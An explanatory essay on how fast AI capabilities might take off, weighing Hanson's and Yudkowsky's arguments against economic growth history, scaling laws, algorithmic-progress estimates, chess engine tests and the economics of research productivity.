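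Pope still thought a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems did AI research or collected new data for their own training. He expected either route to produce a smaller jump than human culture did, and to let people experiment on weaker systems first. Byrnes objected that data is only an input, and that a researcher's judgement about what to test and what the results mean determines how far they get with it.

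### The record up to 2026

Weaker AI systems have turned out to be useful, as Christiano expected. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development on models, whereas chimpanzees can't do even part of an engineer's job. Christiano's main forecast, that world output would double over four years before it doubled over one, remains open because neither has happened yet. Yudkowsky's forecast is even harder to test because he expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until a sufficiently powerful AI appeared.

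The growth of language models also counts against the simplest form of the analogy. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to more than five successive increases as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. The models became far more useful, but no single increase put one model as far ahead of the others as humans are ahead of other animals. The comparison is rough, because parameters are not neurons and the developers also used more data and better methods. Still, tripling or quadrupling the size of an AI system doesn't reliably cause a takeoff.

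METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete has roughly followed an exponential curve for several years. Progress on other measures looks more abrupt. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, broke the earlier trend in computer Go, although it used mostly familiar methods. Progress in mathematics has also been quick. But as Byrnes points out, programs can check mathematical proofs, and systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof use this to learn which of their ideas work. This lets them improve without the kind of judgement that his locked-up mathematicians rely on.

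Smooth improvement can look sudden to users. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the job about 1 per cent of the time. Its completion rate rises to 12 per cent if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, to 54 per cent at 97 per cent, and to 82 per cent at 99 per cent. A fairly small gain in reliability therefore takes the AI from useless to better than many employees. Claude's share of Anthropic's research may have risen from nothing to 26 per cent in six months for a similar reason, because a system can't lead a project until it is good enough at every part of it.

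The human example doesn't show that AI will make a sudden jump, because evolution was selecting for something else and most of what an individual learned was lost when it died. The example does support a weaker claim, that a mind can improve gradually and still become much more powerful when it gains one missing ability that makes its other abilities more valuable. For AI, that ability might be learning from experience after training, judging ideas that no program can check, or doing AI research without people. Developers might achieve it in one step, or in many small ones, since they can sell partial versions.

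## Whether past economic growth is a guide to AI

Hanson prefers to draw precedents from economic history rather than human evolution. In his view, world output has grown steadily for very long periods, separated by a few jumps to a much higher growth rate. Another jump of the same size would make output double within weeks or months. Yudkowsky objected that the people who farmed and industrialised could not improve their own brains, so their history may be a poor guide to researchers who can.

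### Hanson's growth record

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, therefore used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and extra output led to more people instead of richer ones, so population is a rough measure of output. Hanson found that a few periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time, described the last two million years well. He added an earlier period in which animal brains grew, though he noted that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. His *Outside View of Singularity* gives the starting dates:

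| What grew | Began | Doubling time | Speed compared with the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 2 million years ago | about 225,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming economy | 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 200 years ago | about 15 years | 60 times |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson predicted that a similar jump would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. The hunting economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy seven times. The industrial economy has already doubled ten times, so the next jump may be overdue. If the industrial period lasts 16 doublings, as the period of brain growth did, it will end around 2075.

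Growth 60 to 250 times as fast would turn 15 years into between three weeks and three months. The shorter forecast fits the version of the model that Hanson preferred, in which the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years and the world is still partway through the change from farming. That version predicts that the doubling time will next fall to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Another version, which splits the industrial period in two, fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. Its predictions range from under three weeks to four years.

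Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data from before 1900. The version with the extra period predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, and has also done badly since. It places the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020, when growth should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, fast enough to double output in about 12.5 years. But according to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next one took longer.

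*Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings since the year 0 as taking 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. Until about 1975, the pattern looks more like continuous acceleration than a jump between two steady rates. Hanson tried a curve that accelerates continuously, but its average error was 10 per cent and it reached infinity in 2004.

We can't conclude much from the data on past growth. Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, so the steady growth of the hunting economy is largely an assumption. He called the early data "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history doubted that elaborate mathematics told us more than informal argument, because the data were so bad. The record is good evidence that growth rates can rise enormously, so we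 shouldn't assume that today's rate will last, but it is weak evidence about how fast the economy would grow after another jump.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson also suggested how such fast growth could happen. About two-thirds of income in rich countries is wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect far more of the economy than a new source of energy or a better material. He thought the most likely such machine was an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain, model each type of neuron and run the result on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy only thousands.

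An ordinary economy can add machines faster than it can add workers. Suppose output is the square root of the product of the number of machines and the number of workers. Quadrupling the machines alone then only doubles output. If the workers are programs, the economy can buy four times as many of both and get four times the output, so investment no longer has diminishing returns. If such an economy produced enough each year to build 50 per cent more machines and workers, its output would double every 1.7 years without any new inventions.

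IEEE Spectrum gives three reasons for expecting even faster growth. People take decades to raise and educate, whereas a company could copy a machine worker whenever it needed another, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so machine workers would get cheaper at that speed too. A growing economy would also spend more on computers, which would improve faster as more people used and studied them.

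Wages need not fall at first. Hanson compared the economy's tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. As machines take over the low-lying tasks, the tasks left to people become more valuable, as car designers did when cars became cheap. If most human jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise in the sea would flood nearly all of them at once. Emulations would have this effect because they could do almost anything a person can.

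Nobody has emulated a human brain, and today's AI systems work differently, but the argument applies to any machines that can be copied and can do most mental work as well as people. It doesn't assume that the machines are cleverer than people or become cleverer over time, which Yudkowsky thought was the most important part.

### The Lucas critique

His objection has the same form as a famous argument about inflation. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve, so governments seemed able to create jobs by accepting higher inflation. Suppose workers agree their wages for the year and prices then rise by an unexpected 5 per cent. Firms earn more from each sale but pay the same wages, so they hire more people. But if prices rise by 5 per cent every year, workers expect it and ask for 5 per cent more pay, so firms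 no longer have a reason to hire more people.

In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the old curve relating inflation to unemployment had depended on the Federal Reserve trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern in past statistics may depend on the old policy, so economists need to model what people want and what limits them to predict the effects of a new one.

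Yudkowsky applied this to a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that showed computers becoming as powerful as a human brain and later a billion times as powerful, with chips improving at the same rate throughout. Yudkowsky asked why the rate wouldn't change once such minds were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because the rate at which chips improve depends on how fast engineers can improve them. He imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people, and so would experience as much time in 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He thought it would be strange if they still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

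The growth record contains a clearer example of Lucas's point. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, growth used to speed up because more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, people had fewer children as output rose, and since about 1900 growth has been roughly constant. Extrapolations of the earlier acceleration, such as the curve that reached infinity in 2004, depended on the unstated assumption that richer parents would keep having more children.

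That trend broke downwards, though, and we can't predict from the Lucas critique alone which way a trend will break. Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that better researchers would speed up progress by more than rising difficulty slows it down. Human brains grew a great deal during the hunting period of Hanson's record, but we have too few population estimates to tell whether economic growth sped up as brains grew.

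Economic output is also an indirect measure of thinking. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky doubted that, before writing existed, a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought. He thought farming mattered less because it increased the population than because it led to writing, which settled farmers invented because they traded repeatedly and kept records of debts. If he is right, Hanson's numbers measure the consequences of new ideas but not how quickly people had them.

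### More minds or better minds

A company with more computing power could run more copies of a mind, or minds that are faster, larger or better designed. Hanson's model includes only the extra copies. Yudkowsky expected extra copies to bring the smallest return, larger or faster minds to bring more, and better design to bring the most.

He gave several reasons:

- A hundred people can't do in one year everything that ten people can do in ten years, because some steps have to wait for others. A fast processor can also do the work of several slow ones by taking turns, but several slow ones can't always replace a fast one.
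- Dividing one processor into ten parts that communicate poorly never makes it better at solving a problem, and often makes it worse. Similarly, he thought four times as many researchers would usually achieve less than the same number with brains four times as large.
- No number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual work, and he attributed most of this difference to better mental algorithms.

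Yudkowsky admitted that this was informal and that he could predict only the direction of the effect. The ranking also leaves out how hard each improvement is to get. An AI company with enough chips can run another thousand copies today, while a better design may take years of research. Extra copies could therefore matter most at first, even if their main contribution is finding the better design.

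Hanson answered that leaving an effect out of a model doesn't mean it is negligible, since every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought the omissions here would all bias Hanson's growth estimates downward.

Hanson also answered that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, so people should test a new concept on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before they rely on it for unfamiliar ones. He worked with emulations because we know a lot about what human minds can do, whereas nobody could measure quantities like the difficulty of improving a mind.

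Economists have since done some of the testing that Hanson asked for. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where progress has needed ever more research effort. These studies make Yudkowsky's idea of a difficulty curve measurable, although the curve is less favourable than he might have hoped. However, people with ordinary brains did the research in these industries too, so the studies can show how fast problems get harder, but not how much more a better mind would get done.

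### Choosing the precedents

Hanson called his method an outside view, a term from psychology. To predict when you'll finish your Christmas shopping, the outside view is to ask when you finished last year. The inside view is to imagine each trip to the shops. In experiments, people who do this become more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson expected people to insist that AI was an exception, as they had during the dotcom boom.

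Yudkowsky replied that everyone who takes an outside view of AI seems to choose different precedents. Kurzweil chose the history of computer chips, which implies steady progress. Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry, which implies an economy that doubles within weeks. Someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true, and this implies no change at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* also disputed Hanson's list of four changes, thinking there had been many more, and gave the evolution of multicellular life as an example.

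Last year's shopping is a good guide to this year's because the two will be much the same. Yudkowsky argued that predicting from past cases works less well when the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. Disagreement over which past cases are the obvious precedents is a sign that the new case is that different.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against Hanson's exact numbers, which rest on two or three earlier jumps, but weaker against using precedents at all. People also disagree about causal models, as the fizzle and explosion scenarios show, and Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He thought people could still examine and check the parts of a causal model, but had no way to decide between two sets of precedents. We can choose between precedents better by asking why each turned out as it did. *Phase transitions and AGI*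 uses economic history in this way, mainly as evidence that population and technology used to drive each other, and only secondarily as a trend to extend.

### One project against the whole economy

Farming and industry made the world grow faster without letting one village or company take over. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson explained this by listing what makes a leader pull far ahead of its competitors. The list in their book includes unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leads shrink when competitors buy from one another, share standards or can see what the others are doing. Hanson thought information had leaked much more easily in the farming and industrial periods than when life began, and he expected it to keep leaking easily.

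A farmer can copy a neighbour's plough, and a country can import another's machines or hire its engineers. But chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes behind our ancestors' better brains by watching, or buy the use of a human brain. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next improvement. He thought this partly explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not.

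In 2026, AI looks more like industry than like the evolution of brains. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, at about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

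Companies can narrow such gaps by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A rival can acquire some of an AI system's abilities by asking it questions and training on the answers, whereas chimpanzees had no such way to acquire our ancestors' abilities.

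A short delay is only a small disadvantage while progress is fairly slow. If capability doubles every year, a company that is three months ahead has about 1.2 times its rival's capability. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the company 8 times its rival's capability, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. A leader could also keep its best system private, so that rivals couldn't train on its outputs. But AI might help rivals copy faster. The present gaps are evidence against a single project pulling far ahead at today's pace, but they don't show that leads would stay small during a fast takeoff.

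Sharing improvements between organisations can also make a takeoff more likely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research at several organisations and finds that progress can sustain itself across the field even when it would fade at each organisation alone. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.4 further improvements at the company that made it. Alone, the company would soon run out of improvements. If two rivals also learn of each improvement and each make another 0.4, the total is 1.2, and the number of improvements keeps growing. The industry could then take off with no company far ahead of the others.

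### The loop through output and investment

AI could also restore the old feedback loop in which higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when families stopped having more children as they got richer. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, higher output could again expand the research workforce by paying for more chips. It would also pay for the chips and data needed to improve AI, which would raise output again.

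The rule for adding up feedback loops shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1 per cent more AI capability brings 0.8 per cent more progress through AI research alone, which is too little to sustain acceleration. Suppose it also raises economic output by 0.5 per cent, which pays for 0.5 per cent more chips, and that each 1 per cent more chips brings 0.6 per cent more progress. The loop through the economy then adds 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. This brings the total to 1.1, so each doubling of AI capability takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before.

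Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition of this kind. In their model, research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This happened even though AI still couldn't do some tasks, provided that automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

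The six-year figure depends on the model's assumptions. Ord's point about the length of a round matters especially for the loop through the economy. A company can put a better algorithm to use within days, but it has to sell its services, raise money and build data centres before higher output gives it more computing power.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 per cent chance that the feedback loop from better software could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements based on qualitative arguments. They suggest that the loops that depend most on factories are also the most likely to keep accelerating.

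AI might speed up economic growth even if its self-improvement stalled. In a review of economic models, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if research were not automated. Automating research would bring the change sooner but might not be enough on its own. This supports Hanson's argument that an economy could grow very fast with machines no smarter than people, as long as it could keep building more of them.

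## What more computing power and better algorithms have bought

AI companies improve their models mainly by training them with more computing power and by finding better algorithms and data. Extra computing power has diminishing returns on every common measure, but companies have bought so much more of it each year that progress has not slowed. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for a given result, probably by a factor of two to ten a year. Much of that gain seems to depend on having a lot of computing power.

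### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Its error is high when it gives a low probability to the piece that actually comes next. A scaling law is an equation that relates this error to the size of the model, the amount of training text or the computing power that went into training. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reduce it to a relation between error and computing power, which we can write as

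error = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5)

Here C is the number of calculations in the training run. The 1.69 is a floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly.

A run of 10²¹ calculations leaves the error 0.64 above the floor. Runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large leave it 0.45, 0.31 and 0.22 above. Each tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable error, so halving that error takes about 90 times as much computing power. Over the thousandfold increase, the probability the model typically gives the right piece of text rises from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. At the floor it would be about 18 per cent.

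The same spending looks more productive on other scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and that this gain has held roughly steady over many orders of magnitude.

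METR measures models by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how this length changes with computing power alone. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. One per cent more training compute was associated with tasks about 0.45 per cent longer. At that rate, ten times the compute makes tasks about 2.8 times as long, and doubling their length takes about 4.6 times the compute. The evidence is limited to two families, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

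Even on this scale, each unit of computing power adds less than the one before. Suppose a model trained with 1 unit can do one-hour tasks. Increasing that to 10 units adds 1.8 hours to the task length, or about 12 minutes per added unit. Going from 10 units to 100 adds another 5.2 hours, or about 3.5 minutes per added unit.

### Returns per chip and per year

Progress over time looks much better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR's task length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is growth of about 3.6-fold a year over the longer period and nearly 7-fold a year since 2023.

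This is compatible with diminishing returns because the inputs have grown so quickly. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and the computing power used in training runs 4- to 5-fold. If a training run grows 4.5-fold and the algorithms stay the same, the tasks that AI can complete should get about twice as long. Better algorithms have to account for the rest of the increase.

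If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, a company with a fixed budget and no better algorithms could lengthen the tasks its AI can complete by only about 17 per cent a year. To expand its training runs 4.5-fold a year, it would have to roughly triple its spending every year.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled the effect of slower spending growth using OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2033, instead of by 2029 if the old trend continues. Their model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments and not on the number or ability of researchers, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone. If that assumption is wrong, the delay could be much shorter.

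### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers infer an algorithm's efficiency from how much computing power different models needed to reach the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each piece of training text became more effective every year. The best fit implied that the computing power needed to reach a given level of error halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency a year. They compared progress before and after several dates and found no strong evidence that it had sped up.

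Their estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues tried to include later training, which teaches models to reason and follow instructions, by working backwards from task length. If task length grows 3.5-fold a year, matching that growth with fixed algorithms would take about 16 times as much computing power each year. The computing power used in training runs grew only about 4.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better algorithms and data.

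The highest estimate, tenfold a year for all stages of training, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its author also worked on the 2024 study. The figure is a judgement based on a review of the other estimates, several of which were well above threefold, rather than a new calculation. Tadepalli was more interested in the cost of running a trained model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The main source on running costs implies a gain of about 3.2-fold a year, which falls to 2.5-fold when Tadepalli combines it with estimates based on training.

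| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages and years. The first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, which a study of pretraining up to 2023 would not include. The data are also thin, so comparing a single pair of models can give a misleading trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month, that gain would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year.

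Some of the gain also comes from better data, which may have taken computing power to produce that the estimates leave out. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But that 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, correcting this could change their estimate a great deal, and the true rate might be as little as a ninth of theirs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three headline figures, including theirs, imply halving times of six to eight months. This agreement gives their estimate less support than it seems to, because one of the three figures is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another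 is based on the price of running models.

A simpler check avoids most of these problems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This comparison covers only one fairly low level of performance, but it makes a gain of at least twofold a year easy to believe.

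### Does each investment raise the return on the other?

Yudkowsky's 2013 report gives a business example of how size can make an improvement more valuable. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1 per cent is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. In the same way, an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training frees more chips for a company that has more of them. The percentage saved could also rise with scale, which would be a stronger effect.

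Gundlach and colleagues tested for the stronger effect by training small language models of at most 29 million parameters. They began with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most replacements changed the computing power needed to reach a given error by less than a factor of two. Improvements also overlapped. Their separate gains over an older design multiply to 21.7-fold, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

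Then they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. Avoidable error fell as a power of computing power, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. (Both exponents are lower than in the DeepMind law, which was based on different text.) The gap between the designs therefore widens with scale. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as much at a lower level. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. By contrast, a transformer without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost as well as a modern one.

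By 2023, the trend for notable models had reached about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, although the largest runs used far more. Extending the curves to that size gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. For runs of 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain is about 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues give annual gains of 2.5-fold at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale, but the totals here work out at about 2.1-fold and 1.3-fold a year.

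The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, because these totals depend on extending the LSTM's curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ calculations held fixed.

Computing power has diminishing returns under both designs, although Gundlach and colleagues describe the result as "increasing returns to scale". Ten times as much computing power removes about 14 per cent of the LSTM's avoidable error and about 19 per cent of the transformer's. The transformer gains more from added computing power, but each further tenfold increase still removes less error than the last.

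Even the claim that transformers gain more than LSTMs from extra computing power depends on the units. According to the fitted curves, at 10²² calculations the LSTM has far more error left to remove, so ten times as much computing power would cut its error by about 0.19 and the transformer's by only 0.15. But if we measure a transformer by the computing power an LSTM would need to match it, returns increase, because a tenfold larger transformer run multiplies that amount by about 24.

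The measured rate of progress also depends on the design chosen for comparison. Suppose developers keep training larger versions of one modern design and never improve it. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Some measured progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few old ideas on ever larger computers.

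Computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. A method that looks useless in a small experiment might be the best one at full scale, and a developer without enough chips would never find out.

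Some evidence points the other way. The 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 came after the switch to transformers and at a modest level of performance. Epoch AI also observes that models had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain both, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data or anything developed after 2023. It is quite possible that the gains from better designs depend heavily on scale while the gains from better data depend on it much less.

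### The chess evidence

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware. He argued that in any field where computers were visibly improving, people would usually do better with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. His main example was chess, where programs written by a few enthusiasts seemed to have contributed more to progress than Intel's enormous effort on chips.

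Later tests support this for chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, which the author rated at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions in 2020, with only the computing power of a 1997 home computer. It still rated about 3,000. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997. The author estimated that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a processor already on sale in 1994.

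*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* looks at the opposite swap. As a chess program gets more computing power, the rating gain from each further increase shrinks towards zero. Newer programs reach that point later, so an old program can make only limited use of a modern computer.

These tests may overstate software's contribution. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes matches between old and new programs at several levels of computing power, to measure how much of the newer programs' advantage comes from being designed for faster machines. It also points out that programmers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs, so Stockfish running on a 1997 computer would benefit from calculations that no 1997 computer had done.

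### Hardware against software in language models

For language models, the answer depends on what counts as a modern computer. If it is one that costs the same as the old one, ten years of Moore's law makes it about 32 times as powerful. Algorithms for notable models improved far more, 3,360-fold by one estimate and 22,000-fold by another, so Yudkowsky was right about large models. For runs of 10¹⁶ calculations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold, so the new computer would have a slight advantage.

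But AI companies also spent far more on computers. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. Their estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms over the same years is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction to larger models and more training text, and 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms.

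If better algorithms need scale, they would have helped an earlier developer even less. By the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, a model trained with the algorithms of 2023 on an earlier budget of 10¹⁶ calculations would roughly match an LSTM trained with 2 × 10¹⁷. A typical notable model in 2023 had a budget of 1.3 × 10²² calculations, about 65,000 times as many. An LSTM trained on that budget would have easily outperformed the earlier developer's model, even though that model used newer algorithms.

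So Yudkowsky underestimated how much companies could achieve by buying more computing power, though he did consider the possibility in his 2013 report. One way he suggested a takeoff might start was for somebody rich to use an unprecedented amount of computing power on "algorithms which don't entirely fail to scale". He also called it pointless to predict AI from Moore's law alone, because better algorithms keep changing what hardware can achieve. The difference between LSTMs and transformers is a good example.

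Yudkowsky, however, considered it most likely that a takeoff would start with an AI rewriting its own code on the computers it already has. Since 2012 there has been no clear example of algorithms improving at the usual rate for long while computing power stayed fixed. Such an AI could still look for better data or for designs that make better use of its chips, but it could not count on the gains that past developers got by running the same algorithms on ever larger computers.

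## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

An AI company with a fixed number of chips can still improve its models through research. But research usually gets harder as a field advances, because people find the easiest ideas first. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also gives the company more researchers, or better ones. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. Economists have an equation that compares the two.

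### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe economies in which the number of researchers kept rising but growth did not:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress increases when more people work at once. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only about 62% more progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

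The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% each time the technology doubles. To keep the growth rate constant, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) with every doubling.

The return on research, r, is λ divided by β. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, technology doubles r times for every doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 2, each doubling of technology requires 41% more effort than the last to take the same amount of time. If r is 1, it requires 100% more, and if r is 0.5, 300% more.

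### Chips, crops and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much harder research has become in several industries. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. To estimate productivity, they chose cases with good records of both research effort and results, and divided results by effort.

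Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The density of components on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), the paper puts the fall in research productivity at 7% a year.

The researchers found the same pattern in farming. The crops were corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat (Van Reenen 2017, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a short summary by one of the researchers). Yields kept improving only because research spending kept rising, according to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017).

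Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings of chip density, the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, and each researcher now adds far more density than before. That is true, but it doesn't affect the question about AI, because the equation compares percentage growth in technology with percentage growth in effort, and a self-improving AI would increase both.

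The chip figures imply a high return on research. If productivity falls by 7% a year, keeping up the usual pace takes about 16% more researchers for each two-year doubling, which makes r about 4.8. Bloom and colleagues' results for the whole American economy imply an r of only about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation, it got about 0.25.

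### When AI systems do the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good provides twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to A:

E = kA

dA/dt = (kA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent on A is the m of the earlier growth equation, so progress speeds up when 1 + λ − β is above 1. This happens when λ is greater than β, or in other words when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, so his r and the one used here are different numbers.)

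GovAI works through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39). For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times (log₂(10) ÷ 0.39).

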